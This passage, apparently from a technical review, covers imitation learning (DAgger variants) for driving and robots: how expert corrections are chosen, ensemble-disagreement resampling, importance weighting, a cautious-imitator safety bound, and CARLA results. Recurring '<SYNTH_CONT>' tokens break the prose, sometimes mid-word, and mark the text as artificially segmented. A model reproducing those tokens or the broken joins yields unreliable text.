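| EnsembleDAgger | 88.8 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Diff-DAgger | not run | 94.1 | 84.2 |
| DISEIL | 91.3 | 96.1 | 88.6 |

EnsembleDAgger did 3 to 4 points better than random choice on the robot tasks and slightly worse on the grid. Its standard errors on the robot tasks were 2.6 and 4.9 points, so the gains may be noise. The random control had an advantage, because it chose only among episodes known to have failed. These results suggest that disagreement between policies adds little for an engineer who can already detect failures. Diff-DAgger's clear lead in block pushing shows that a different signal can add more.

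DISEIL uses the same signal as Diff-DAgger to find the moment in each failed episode when the policy became unreliable. It describes that moment with six numbers, such as the object's position and angle, and groups similar failures. After DISEIL has chosen a group, a language model proposes a starting position for the next demonstration, and a program checks that the position is possible.

The grouping seems to matter most. When Khanal and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always corrected the failure with the highest error, success fell by an average of 4.4 points, although each demonstration was about as new to the policy as before. The new rule may have kept correcting the same kind of failure.

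Random choice has a related problem, because it selects each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs, so rare kinds are diluted again when the engineer allocates the expert's time. If one kind makes up 2% of failures, 20 random corrections have only a 33% chance of including it.

DISEIL doesn't fully solve this problem. It considers only groups of failures that are nearly as large as the largest one, so that a single odd failure can't use up a demonstration. It could therefore pass over a failure in which a child runs into the road once in a round. DISEIL also uses a memory of earlier corrections to avoid repeats, but removing that memory lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The grouping also relies on exact positions from the simulator, and the success rates don't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

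*VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty more modestly, to save a person from watching whole recordings. A simulated robot hand attempts a task alone. If it fails, the program runs the policy ten times at each step with dropout and finds the three moments with the highest variance. A person watches a two-second clip of each, picks one, and takes over from that point in virtual reality.

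After 50 initial demonstrations and 100 corrections, the hand placed a pan on a burner in 72% of ordinary trials when the person watched clips. It succeeded in 67% when the person watched full recordings, and in 50% with 150 ordinary demonstrations. Full recordings worked better than clips on harder versions of two other tasks, opening a drawer and turning a valve, by 6 percentage points on each. Clips reduced the time per correction from 17–21 seconds to 10–13 seconds.

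Using uncertainty therefore saved a lot of time but did not consistently improve the choice of corrections. VR-DAgger reviews only failed episodes, so a near miss in a successful episode never gets a correction. DISEIL has the same limitation.

### An imitator with a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that the learner is unlikely to cause a disaster the expert would avoid. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a result of this kind for an idealised learner. The result applies even if the environment never restarts, as when a car can't be replaced after a crash.

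The learner begins with a list of possible models of the expert, each with a prior weight. Whenever the expert acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the action well gain weight. It then ranks the models and treats one as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models above it. The probabilities of acting and asking are

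```
P(learner takes action a) = lowest probability any plausible model gives a
P(learner asks)           = 1 − sum of these over all actions
```

Suppose three plausible models give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and not braking 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The learner brakes with probability 0.3, carries on without braking with probability 0.1, and asks the expert to choose with probability 0.6. At the amber light, where all the models give each action 0.5, the learner never asks. It therefore asks only when the models differ, however random the expert's behaviour is. If even one plausible model rules out an action, the learner won't take that action unless the expert chooses it, whereas averaging the models could still give the action a high probability.

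Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks less and less over time, and that the true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Now take any bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the expert acted all the time. The probability that the event happens under the learner while the true model stays plausible is at most

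```
t²s / L³

s = (number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)
L = log(t²s / 27p) − 3 · log log(1 + (t²s / 27p)^(1/3))
```

The bound approaches zero as p does. DAgger's guarantee is on average cost, and the cost of each step has a fixed maximum, so it can't single out a rare catastrophe in this way.

However, the bound shrinks extremely slowly as p falls, because it depends on p only through a logarithm. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, t²s is about 5 × 10¹⁶, and the bound falls below 1 only if p is smaller than 10 to the power −100,000. The bound also doesn't apply if the true model drops out of the plausible set, which has a probability of up to α/w, here 10%. A smaller α reduces that chance but makes s larger.

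The learner may do far better in practice than this worst case. In a toy example, it imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the steps that required a choice. No client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

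Three obstacles prevent the method, as stated, from running on a real car. The list must contain an exact model of the expert, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic for a real demonstrator. Choosing α requires an estimate of the true model's initial weight, and they have no general method for making one. A list broad enough to describe a human driver, such as all programs that run within a time limit, would be far too long to update at every step.

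An ensemble replaces this list with a handful of networks. The guarantee no longer holds, because the ensemble might not include a network that matches the expert.

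## How are rare dangerous states given more weight in training?

The rules for calling an expert determine which states enter the dataset. Most methods then train on every stored example equally often. *DADAgger* and Zurbrügg and colleagues, for instance, use dropout only to choose what the expert should label or correct. Resampling changes how often training uses the examples it already has, so it needs no extra driving or labels. It can counter dilution, but it can't supply examples that the setup deleted or never recorded.

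A program first needs a way to identify which examples should get extra training. Khanal and colleagues mention methods that put more weight on states where the expert corrected the learner. This makes sense when a human took over because of danger. But in plain DAgger, the expert labels every state, and the label "brake hard" doesn't show whether the car was approaching a child or a red light. Ensemble disagreement is one score that a program can compute for any state without human help.

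### Resampling by disagreement, step by step

After each round of driving, the program runs all K networks on every stored state and records the variance of the actions they propose. It then draws training examples with probability

```
P(i) = (1 − η) · (v_i + c)^α / Σ_j (v_j + c)^α  +  η / N
```

Here v_i is the variance across the networks in stored state i, and N is the number of stored states. The small constant c gives a state some chance of being drawn even if its variance is zero. The power α sets how strongly variance affects the draw, and η is the share of draws that don't depend on variance.

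In the earlier example of five braking networks, the variance was 0.08 for the pedestrian they disagreed about and 0.00004 on the open road. Ignoring c and η, training draws the pedestrian state 2,000 times as often as the open road with α = 1 and about 45 times as often with α = 0.5. With α = 0, all states are equally likely. If 400 of 100,000 states had the higher variance and the rest had the lower one, those 400 would make up 89% of the draws with α = 1 and 15% with α = 0.5.

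The uniform draws ensure that training still includes ordinary driving. If η is one half, training uses every state at least half as often as it would without resampling. Karli and Fitzgerald trained a robot arm only on new demonstrations, with no such minimum for old ones, and its success rate fell by half.

The full DAgger loop looks like this, with the car driving on the average of the K networks' actions:

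```
D ← labelled states from the first round
train K networks on D
for each later round:
    drive several trips; the expert labels every state visited
    add these states to D; N ← size of D
    for every state i in D:
        v[i] ← variance of the K networks' actions in state i
    compute P[i] for every state from the formula above
    for each of the K networks, repeat until trained:
        draw a batch from D, taking state i with probability P[i]
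        w[i] ← (1 / (N · P[i]))^β
        update the network, multiplying the error in state i by w[i]
return the networks from the round that does best in validation
```

No published work seems to have tested this exact loop, but its parts are standard. The power formula and the weights w come from prioritised experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2015.

The loop recomputes every score in every round because the networks' uncertainty about a state changes with training. Their uncertainty about a near miss may fall between rounds two and five, or rise if they forget how to handle it. With five networks and 100,000 states, recomputing the scores takes 500,000 forward passes. Training the networks for ten passes over the data takes 5 million forward passes and as many backward passes, so recomputing the scores adds well under a tenth to the computation.

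Fresh scores differ little between stored states if the networks fit their labels well, because the networks then agree on all of them. If each network trains on a different random part of the data, the program can instead score each state using only the networks that didn't train on it. The scores may also swing from round to round if training starts from scratch each time. Extra training on a near miss makes the networks agree on it, which lowers its score, so the next round trains on it less and the disagreement may return. Averaging the scores over several rounds should dampen these swings.

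The choice of networks used to compute the uncertainty score also matters. In *Query the Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) object to ensembles that run alongside an agent without controlling it. Such an ensemble measures its own uncertainty, which can drift away from the agent's during training. If the agent forgets something the ensemble has retained, the score won't show it.

### What resampling does to a batch

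Take the dataset from the earlier worked example, with 400 dangerous states among 100,000. Suppose first that the program knows which ones they are and wants them to make up 10% of each batch. If it draws each of them x times as often as an ordinary state, then

```
400x / (400x + 99,600) = 0.10
```

which gives x ≈ 28. This costs the ordinary states little, since training still uses each of them about 90% as often as before. The larger risk lies with the 400. Over a million draws, training uses each of them about 250 times and may memorise those particular pedestrians instead of learning to brake for others. It also repeats any wrong label 250 times. *Physical AI* notes that adding corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures, and heavy repetition makes both conditions more important.

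In practice the program doesn't know which states are dangerous. Suppose it uses disagreement to flag 5,000 states, of which 300 are dangerous, and fills half of each batch with flagged states. Dangerous states make up 6% of that half, or 3% of the whole batch. The other half comes from the 95,000 unflagged states, which include the remaining 100 dangerous ones, and these add about 0.05%.

| How training draws examples | Dangerous share | Dangerous examples per batch of 64 | Batches with none |
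|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.4% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Dangerous states known, weight 28 | 10% | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| Half from the 5,000 flagged states | 3% | 2.0 | 14% |

Even this rather imprecise signal raises the share of dangerous states more than sevenfold, but 47% of each batch now consists of harmless states that were flagged. Filling the whole batch with flagged states would raise the dangerous share only to 6%, and any further increase would require a more precise signal.

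Training now uses each of the 100 dangerous states that the ensemble missed only about half as often as it would with uniform draws. In some of these states, all the networks may agree on the wrong action, so the average improvement can hide a loss in the cases that most need correcting.

### Why full correction undoes the emphasis

The weight w in the loop is an importance weight. It reduces the influence of examples that training draws unusually often:

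```
w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β
```

On average, state i's contribution to an update is proportional to P(i) · w_i, which is proportional to P(i) to the power 1 − β. With β = 0 there is no correction, so a state drawn 28 times as often as usual has 28 times the usual influence. With β = 1, training still draws the state 28 times as often but counts each error 1/28 as much, so it minimises the same average error as it would without resampling. With β = 0.5, the state has about 5.3 times the usual influence, and the 400 dangerous states have an effective share of about 2%.

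Full correction (β = 1) may still have some benefit. Under uniform sampling, a dangerous example appears at full weight in roughly every fourth batch. With resampling and full correction, nearly every batch contains several dangerous examples, each with a small weight. Their total influence is the same but is spread more evenly across batches, which might reduce how far the network drifts between updates on dangerous examples. It doesn't help a network that is too small to fit both 400 dangerous states and 1,000 harmless ones.

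Correcting for uneven sampling makes sense in reinforcement learning because the value of an action is an average over outcomes that partly depend on chance, and drawing the surprising outcomes more often distorts that average. Alverio and colleagues therefore start the correction at β = 0.3 and raise it to 1 during training. In DAgger the target is the expert's action, so if the expert always acts the same way in a given state, repeating the example doesn't change the target.

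Resampling by error can bias the network when the instructor is inconsistent. Suppose the instructor brakes at 70% of amber lights, and the network has learned to output 0.7. The squared error is 0.09 when the label is "brake" and 0.49 when it is "carry on". If the program draws examples in proportion to their error, 70% of the draws will be "carry on", although only 30% of the labels are. Training then pushes the network away from the instructor's real habits. Resampling by disagreement avoids this because disagreement depends on the camera image and not on the label, so both kinds of label get the same boost.

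### Disagreement or error?

Every state in DAgger's dataset has a label, so the program could also score states by error instead of disagreement. The table compares the two scores in three situations from the earlier sections, with an instructor who brakes at half of all amber lights.

| Stored state | Ensemble disagreement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, networks disagree | 0.08 | 0.33 |
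| Pedestrian ahead, all wrong together | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
| Amber light, inconsistent instructor | about 0 | 0.25 |

Sampling by error selects the pedestrian that all the networks would hit, which sampling by disagreement ranks the same as the open road. But sampling by error also keeps selecting the amber light, where the expert's answers vary and more training cannot reduce the error. Which score works better should therefore depend on how consistent the expert is. Error-based sampling suits a planning program that always gives the same answer, but it is riskier with human labels.

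*Learning visual servo policies via planner cloning* (Viereck, Saenko and Platt, 2020) tested error-based sampling in DAgger. A simulated robot arm, guided by depth images, had to bring a peg above a hole or a block above another block without hitting nearby clutter. The expert was of the first kind, a program that knew the position of every object and planned the shortest path, with a penalty for coming within 2 centimetres of an obstacle. Each stored example's chance of selection depended on its cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the planner's action a low probability.

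Viereck and colleagues conclude that prioritised replay sometimes improved the learner and never made it worse, so they used it in all their other experiments. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they kept the importance weights, which may have cancelled some or all of the extra emphasis, and judged the policies by how often the arm reached its goal, which doesn't distinguish collisions from harmless failures. A policy from a related method, also trained with prioritised replay, collided in 3 of 100 trials on a real arm, but there was no version without prioritised replay for comparison.

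Alverio and colleagues compared sampling training examples by uncertainty with sampling them by prediction error, though in reinforcement learning. Their agent was a dot navigating two-dimensional mazes. Three networks estimated the future reward of each action, and a small extra output on each predicted the next state. The uncertainty score was the spread of these predictions. Over 12 repeats, the agent mastered the longer mazes in fewer steps when it drew uncertain examples more often. Drawing examples with a large prediction error more often made no significant difference.

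The comparison is weaker evidence about DAgger than it might seem. A Q-network's targets are partly its own estimates, whereas DAgger measures error against the expert's action. The Q-network's reliance on its own estimates may also be why Lipton and colleagues' extra sampling of catastrophes failed. The mazes also contained nothing dangerous, so the experiment tested speed of learning, not safety.

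Alverio and colleagues also found that scoring uncertainty by the spread of the reward estimates worked much worse than scoring it by the predicted next states. Their method also used uncertainty to choose practice goals, and adding a little random noise to those scores ruined performance. In maps of one training run, uncertainty fell over time but occasionally jumped back up. They attributed the jumps to forgetting, so an ensemble's uncertainty can sometimes reveal a lost skill.

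### Choosing which examples to keep

When storage is limited, uncertainty can also be used to choose which examples to keep. *Modeling of AUV Dynamics with Limited Resources* (Tešnar, Wehbe and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested this on recordings from Dagon, an underwater vehicle. The networks learned a model of the vehicle, not a policy, by predicting its acceleration from its speed and thruster settings. The data arrived one example at a time, and the program could store only 100.

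The table gives the error on held-out data, summed over the whole run, for six storage rules. The uncertainty came from an ensemble of ten networks in one set of runs and from Monte Carlo dropout in the other.

| Rule for the 100 stored examples | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| Add every new example, discard one at random | 32.4 | 51.0 |
| Add a random share of new examples, discard at random | 28.6 | 40.6 |
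| Keep the most uncertain | 23.0 | 54.8 |
| Add only uncertain examples, discard at random | 21.5 | 46.0 |
| Add only uncertain examples, discard the least uncertain | 24.9 | 42.8 |

All three uncertainty rules beat all three simple ones when an ensemble was used to estimate uncertainty, but with dropout, adding a random share of the new examples did best. The benefit therefore depended on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, and dropout, which needs less compute than an ensemble, didn't estimate uncertainty well enough here.

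Even with the ensemble, random selection had the lowest error at the end of the run, but its total error was higher because its error rose sharply partway through. Tešnar and colleagues conclude that using uncertainty makes learning more stable but may be no better than random selection over a long period. They acknowledge that their tuning procedure may have disadvantaged random selection. The uncertainty rules did poorly when the store was very small. Training on all the data at once gave about a fifth of the best rule's final error.

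The held-out data came from evenly spaced moments in the recording, so common manoeuvres dominate these figures. A rule could halve the total error and still lose the few examples of a rare manoeuvre.

### The closest test in online imitation

Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, trained an online imitator that practises some stored examples more than others, partly according to uncertainty. Their robot picks up and places objects on command. When it is uncertain, it shows its plan to a teacher, who approves or corrects it before the robot moves. The dataset therefore records whether the learner was right as well as how uncertain it was. The program combines both with the age of the example:

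```
c = λ · u + (1 − λ) · age
p = 1 − r · (b^(1−c) − 1) / (b − 1)
P(i) is proportional to p^α
```

Here u is the uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and age runs from 0 for the newest examples to 1 for the oldest. The teacher's verdict r is 1 if the plan was right, −1 if it was wrong and 0 if the teacher gave none. In the robot experiments, λ was 0.5, b was 10 and α was 1.5.

For a new example with an uncertainty of 0.2, the priority p is 1.77 if the robot was wrong and 0.23 if it was right, so training draws the mistake about 22 times as often as the success. At an uncertainty of 0.8, it draws the mistake only 2.8 times as often. Training therefore draws confident mistakes most often, whereas sampling by disagreement alone would draw them least often. As an example ages, its priority moves towards 1 whether the robot was right or wrong, because the result from an old version of the learner is weak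 evidence about the current one.

A confident mistake can get this priority only if the teacher sees it. The robot asks for help when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and on a random fifth of occasions regardless of uncertainty. The threshold adjusts so that the teacher sees about 90% of all mistakes. The teacher could still not see most mistakes of one rare kind if the robot is always confident when it makes them.

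To test the sampling rule, Luijkx and colleagues gave simulated robots three packing tasks in turn and collected 150 demonstrations on each. They trained ten policies with the rule and ten that drew examples uniformly. The two groups did about equally well on the first task. When the task switched to new shapes, the policies trained with the rule adapted slightly faster at first, but the two groups ended up performing equally well. After the larger switch to household objects, the policies trained with the rule succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. Luijkx and colleagues explain that under uniform sampling, the chance of drawing any particular example falls as the dataset grows, which is the dilution problem.

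The result shows that weighted sampling can speed up learning when new and useful examples are a small part of a large dataset, but not that it preserves old skills. The success rates are for whichever task the robot was learning at the time, and a rule that favours recent examples could make it forget earlier tasks faster. The comparison turns weighting by uncertainty, mistakes and age on or off together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. The uncertainty estimates came from one network's output probabilities, not an ensemble.

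Luijkx and colleagues also set β to 1, so on average the rule didn't change the balance between examples. Any benefit must have come from when and how evenly the robot practised them. A lower β might produce a larger effect, or the extra emphasis might damage common skills.

Having a teacher approve each plan suits slow decisions. In a test with a real robot arm, approval took 3.7 seconds on average, enough time for a car making five decisions a second to make 18 more. A program acting as the expert could give its verdict instantly, but this would add no information to plain DAgger, where the program can already compare the learner's action with the label.

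No published study appears to test directly whether ensemble-weighted sampling reduces failures in rare dangerous states. Such a test would train several DAgger learners on the same trips and labels, vary only how they sample stored examples, and count their failures in a fixed set of dangerous situations. One learner would give extra weight to states known to be dangerous. If it failed as often as the others, the cause would be missing data or the network, and a better uncertainty score couldn't fix the problem.

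### Weighting by rare features

Another approach favours examples that look unusual, whether or not the learner is uncertain about them. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) trained one network to compress each camera image into 25 numbers and a second to rebuild the image from those numbers. One of the numbers was the steering command, learned from a human driver. Others came to represent features such as the weather or nearby vehicles, although nobody had labelled these features.

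For each number, the program counts how common its value is in the training data. The weight of an image x is then proportional to

```
W(x) = Π_i  1 / (Q_i(x) + a)
```

where Q_i(x) is the share of images with a similar value of feature i, and a limits how much a rare value can count. At the start of each pass through the data, the program recalculates the weights and uses them to select half of the images.

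Suppose 5% of images show night driving and 1% show a pedestrian close by. With a = 0.01, an empty road at night gets 16 times the weight of an empty road by day, and a pedestrian by day gets 50 times. The method can therefore give more weight to images of pedestrians even if every network in an ensemble confidently predicts that the car should keep driving. But it also gives more weight to anything else that is rare, including the hot-air balloon over the country road.

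The formula treats each feature separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. Parked cars and children on the pavement are both common in city driving, so a scene where a child steps out between two parked cars may have no single rare feature. Compression may also remove the child altogether. In Amini and colleagues' images, the rebuilt picture was least certain around nearby vehicles and the distant horizon, which they attribute to the limit of 25 numbers. A child far away covers only a few pixels and could disappear in the same way.

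The training data came from about three hours of driving around Boston. Weighted training reached its lowest loss in about half as many updates as ordinary training. Amini and colleagues calculated this loss over all images in their original proportions, so it shows faster learning overall but doesn't show better handling of rare events. They had also removed turns and lane changes from the dataset. In the remaining lane-keeping data, the largest steering errors still mostly came from the few images in which the car pointed sharply towards the middle of the road. They didn't test whether the weighting reduced failures on the road.

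### Restarting near danger

Resampling can only repeat dangerous states that the learner has already met. With a simulator, an engineer can create new ones by returning the car to a moment shortly before a near miss and letting the learner drive on from there while the expert labels each state. Ten restarts per round, with five dangerous states each, would add 50, compared with the 0.4 that ordinary driving added in the tenth round of the worked example. Restarts can also provide states from late in a dangerous situation, which the learner doesn't reach when the expert takes over early.

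Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated vehicle to reach a target while avoiding the walls and another vehicle that moved at random. The vehicle still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, and they suspected that it was forgetting about crashes as they became rarer. They saved the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward, and started each later episode from one of these saved states with a fixed probability.

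The vehicle became more cautious, but its average reward didn't improve. It may still have crashed less, because reaching the target added 1 point and crashing subtracted 1, so avoiding one crash and missing one target would cancel out. Their restart method, which they call naive, was also a weak form of the idea. Each restart went back to the beginning of the episode, and since the other vehicle moved at random, the dangerous encounter might not happen again.

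Starting closer to the crash would make the encounter more likely, but the engineer has to choose the restart point carefully. If the car restarts at full speed 6 metres from the pedestrian, it cannot avoid the collision. At 16 metres it can practise an emergency stop, and at 40 metres it can practise slowing down early enough not to need one, although a learner that already does this well will produce few dangerous states.

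Extra caution can appear in imitation learning too, even if every label is correct. Suppose one in a hundred dark shapes at the roadside is a pedestrian, the rest are shadows, and they all look identical on camera. The expert, a program that knows what each shape is, brakes only for the pedestrian. If restarts or resampling make the pedestrian cases 28 times as common, about 22% of these images will be labeled "brake" instead of 1%, and the car will start to slow down for shadows. Sampling by ensemble disagreement avoids this particular distortion, because identical-looking images get the same score.

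## What has been measured in driving?

In 2020, Prakash, Behl and colleagues ran DAgger in dense simulated city traffic and found that extra rounds could make the car drive worse (*Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*). They also compared several ways of choosing which states to keep, and choosing by uncertainty performed poorly. It did better in some other driving experiments, though few of those measured how a learner's behaviour in rare dangerous states changed from round to round.

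### DAgger in dense traffic

The car drove in CARLA. Its network received a camera image and a navigation command, such as "turn left", and controlled the steering, throttle and brake. Prakash and colleagues first cloned the expert from 10 hours of driving in one town, in four kinds of weather. In each later round the learner drove for about 15 hours, and the expert labelled the states it visited.

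Plain DAgger stores all of this driving. Prakash and colleagues' version stores only "critical states", in which the learner's brake signal differs sharply from the expert's. They chose the brake because most collisions and red-light violations happened when the car didn't brake enough. They set the threshold for this difference so that the first round contributed about 2 hours of critical states, then kept it fixed. A learner that brakes better therefore adds fewer states, and training ended once a round added less than half an hour of them.

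They also fixed the dataset's size at 10 hours. The program makes room for new critical states by deleting randomly chosen examples of the original expert driving. It never deletes critical states from earlier rounds, whereas an ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest data.

These two changes directly reduce dilution. If plain DAgger adds 15 hours to the original 10, the 2 hours of critical states make up 8% of the dataset. Storing only the critical states raises their share to 17%, and the fixed buffer raises it to 20%. The gap widens in later rounds because plain DAgger adds more routine driving each time and the buffer removes more of it.

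The table gives the number of successful episodes out of 100 after each of three rounds. An episode fails if the car hits something or runs out of time.

| Method | Training town and weather | Training town, new weather |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DAgger | 46, 46, 36 | 41, 39, 38 |
| Critical states only | 47, 50, 57 | 25, 47, 27 |
| Critical states and fixed buffer | 47, 60, 58 | 26, 47, 54 |

Prakash and colleagues attribute the fall from 46 to 36 to what they call rare modes. Each round of DAgger adds mostly examples of driving straight along a lane, so the data's variety grows too slowly relative to its size. The car then fails to learn how to react in rare situations, such as being very close to a pedestrian or another vehicle. They attribute the critical-states version's late decline in new weather to overfitting to the training conditions. Adding the buffer seems to have prevented this.

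The results fit dilution well, since leaving out routine driving turned a decline into a rise. But Prakash and colleagues didn't measure the car's error near pedestrians after each round, so it's unclear whether the car lost a skill or never had it. The decline might also be partly luck, since with 100 episodes per test, a drop of ten percentage points has a standard error of about seven.

A separate experiment makes the decline less certain. Prakash and colleagues trained DAgger with five random seeds, starting from expert data in which they had disturbed the steering so that the expert had to recover. They tested it in a new town with new weather. Average success was 14.6 before DAgger and 15.2, 13.2 and 17.8 over three rounds, so it did not fall steadily. These conditions were much harder than the training town, so both results can be right. Their own method reached 24.8, 25.4 and 27.0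 in the same test, with little variation between seeds. The benefit of selecting states is therefore better established than the claim that plain DAgger gets worse.

Success rates can also hide differences in how dangerous the driving is. In one comparison in the new town and weather, a cloned policy succeeded in 26 episodes and the policy trained with both changes succeeded in 25. The cloned policy mostly failed by hitting other vehicles. The other policy mostly ran out of time because it waited at red lights or got stuck in traffic, and it had far fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians.

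Prakash and colleagues also drove with an ensemble of the policies from all rounds, and success in the new town and weather rose from 25 to 35. This hints at forgetting, since earlier policies may still have handled situations that the last one no longer could. However, ensembles often do better because their members' errors cancel out, and in the training town with new weather this one did slightly worse than the single policy.

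### Uncertainty against simpler rules

Prakash and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the critical states. Every version started from the same policy, cloned from 10 hours of disturbed expert driving.

| How the program chose states | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no states added | 36 | 40 | 18 | 24 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 39 | 36 | 23 | 27 |
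| Error in all three controls | 50 | 48 | 30 | 28 |
| Braking error | 50 | 57 | 33 | 26 |
| Junctions and turns | 55 | 51 | 33 | 23 |
| Expert's own states with the highest error | 51 | 54 | 23 | 26 |

To measure uncertainty, they ran the network 100 times on each state with half the units switched off, and took the variance of the controls. Selecting states this way barely improved the car's driving. They conclude that high uncertainty doesn't correlate with critical scenarios.

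Selecting by braking error worked much better in three of the four conditions. In new weather, it also worked better than selecting by the average error across all three controls. An error of 0.3 in the brake alone gives the same average as an error of 0.1 in each control, but it is more likely to cause a crash.

Of the alternatives to uncertainty, the junction rule most weakens the case for using it. The rule keeps any state where the navigation command is something other than "follow the lane". It uses no information from the network, yet it did about as well as selecting states by braking error. Someone who knows where cars tend to crash can apparently get most of the benefit without measuring uncertainty.

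The method in the last row is the closest to pure resampling, because it selects only from states that the expert visited. In the training town it worked as well as any other method. In the new town it had 23 successes, compared with 33 for selecting by braking error from states the learner had reached. The expert's driving contains no close encounters caused by the learner's own mistakes.

The differences of a few points are weak evidence against ensemble disagreement, because policies trained the same way may differ by more than that. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy cloned by what appears to be the same recipe as the starting policy succeeded in 45 episodes in the training conditions, compared with 36 for the starting policy. The 21-point gap between uncertainty and braking error in new weather is stronger evidence.

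But dropout only approximates an ensemble, and it performed worse than one in Tešnar and colleagues' storage experiment. An ensemble of ten separately trained driving networks might have flagged different states.

The comparison also favours braking error, because computing that error requires the expert's label for all 15 hours of driving. Uncertainty can pick out states before anyone labels them, which matters if the expert is a person. If the expert is a program that labels everything automatically, this evidence gives little reason to prefer uncertainty.

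### Warnings before an accident

An uncertainty score may be a poor way to choose training data and still be a useful alarm. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, tested this in CARLA with a method called UAIL. The program runs the network 20 times with dropout and sorts the outputs into bins. It then combines four measures:

```
U = (TD · H · VR + λ · SD)²
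```

- H is the entropy of the outputs, which is high when they are spread over many bins.
- VR is the share of outputs outside the most common bin.
- TD is how much the distribution of outputs has changed since the previous step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- SD is the average distance of the outputs from the most common one, and λ brings it to a similar scale.

The program calculates U separately for steering and throttle, adds the two values with a lower weight on throttle, and sums the result over a short time window. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over.

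If ten of the 20 runs output full throttle and the other ten output none, H is 0.69 and VR is 0.5. If this exact split persists for several steps, TD falls to zero, so the first product is also zero and only SD still indicates uncertainty. If all 20 runs agree, U is zero even when they are all wrong.

Cui and colleagues tested the score in a town the network had not seen, on routes where it was known to commit infractions (collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and mounting the kerb). An alarm counted as correct if an infraction followed within a set number of steps, at most ten, or about three seconds. The combined score predicted infractions better than the plain spread of the outputs. Infractions are rarer on ordinary routes, so a larger share of the alarms would be false there.

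The score varied more with the manoeuvre than with whether the town was familiar. Its median averaged 0.79 in the training town and 0.82 in the new one. On empty roads in the training town, the median was 0.69 for following a lane and 0.87 for turning right. A single threshold would therefore tend to flag right turns, and Cui and colleagues suggest a different threshold for each command.

*Uncertainty-Driven Data Aggregation for Imitation Learning in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) replaces dropout with mean-field variational inference, which gives each network weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. "Mean-field" means that the weights vary independently of one another. The program repeatedly draws a set of weights and computes the action. The average uncertainty settled after about ten draws, while the dropout estimate was still fluctuating. The new uncertainty estimate also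 predicted infractions better than dropout for every navigation command.

Uncertainty was weakest as a warning of danger when the car was going straight. The paper's explanation is that driving straight is simple, so the uncertainty is low and less sensitive to danger. This is a serious gap, because an alarm based on uncertainty ought to catch dangers like a child running into a straight road.

The paper also states that it mainly uses data (aleatoric) uncertainty, but its formula, the entropy of the averaged prediction, includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. So even where the alarm works, the result isn't clear evidence that epistemic uncertainty identifies danger.

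Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used a true ensemble. Each model trains on its own random sample of the expert's driving and estimates how likely the expert is to follow a given path over the next few seconds. Disagreement about a path is the variance of its log-likelihood across the models.

The models were trained in one CARLA town and tested on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that were absent from the training data. In 50 scenes that ended in a crash, disagreement among the models four seconds earlier was a useful warning, while the likelihood from a single model was not. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 40 metres in four seconds, which leaves plenty of room to stop.

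This is the best result for ensemble disagreement as a driving alarm, but the test favored the method. The crashes happened on kinds of road for which the models had no data, and missing data makes an ensemble disagree. The result may not carry over to a rare event on a familiar street, such as a child in the road, because nearly everything else in the image looks like the training data.

Filos and colleagues also used the ensemble to choose a path. Their most cautious rule, much like that of Cohen and colleagues, scores each path by the lowest likelihood any model gives it and picks the path with the highest score. In an illustration, three models give likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to a path that leads to a crash, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 to a safe path. Using the first model alone would lead to the crash, but the cautious rule picks the safe path because its lowest likelihood is higher (0.3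 against 0.2).

On roundabouts, this rule raised the share of trips completed without an infraction from 20% with a single model to 42%. On hills the share rose from 70% to 87.5%. The number of infractions per kilometre varied too much between trials to show a clear improvement.

### When uncertainty decides who drives

Cui and colleagues also compared UAIL with two other ways of collecting data from people. Twelve participants drove the simulated car with a steering wheel, giving two hours of driving per method. The first method handed control to the learner at random 40% of the time, as a single round of DAgger might. The second followed DART, which disturbs the expert's driving so that the expert has to show how to recover. With UAIL, the learner drove until its uncertainty passed the threshold.

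The table compares policies trained on the same starter set plus equal amounts of extra data. In the first two rows, the extra data came from existing recordings instead of new driving.

| Extra training data | Infraction rate while collecting | Success, training town | Success, new town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random old recordings | – | 52% | 34% | 0.47 |
| Most uncertain old recordings | – | 68% | 51% | 0.67 |
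| Random handover (DAgger) | 20.1% | 58% | 44% | 0.47 |
| Disturbed expert (DART) | 19.5% | 73% | 51% | 0.51 |
| UAIL | 13.8% | 74% | 61% | 0.63 |

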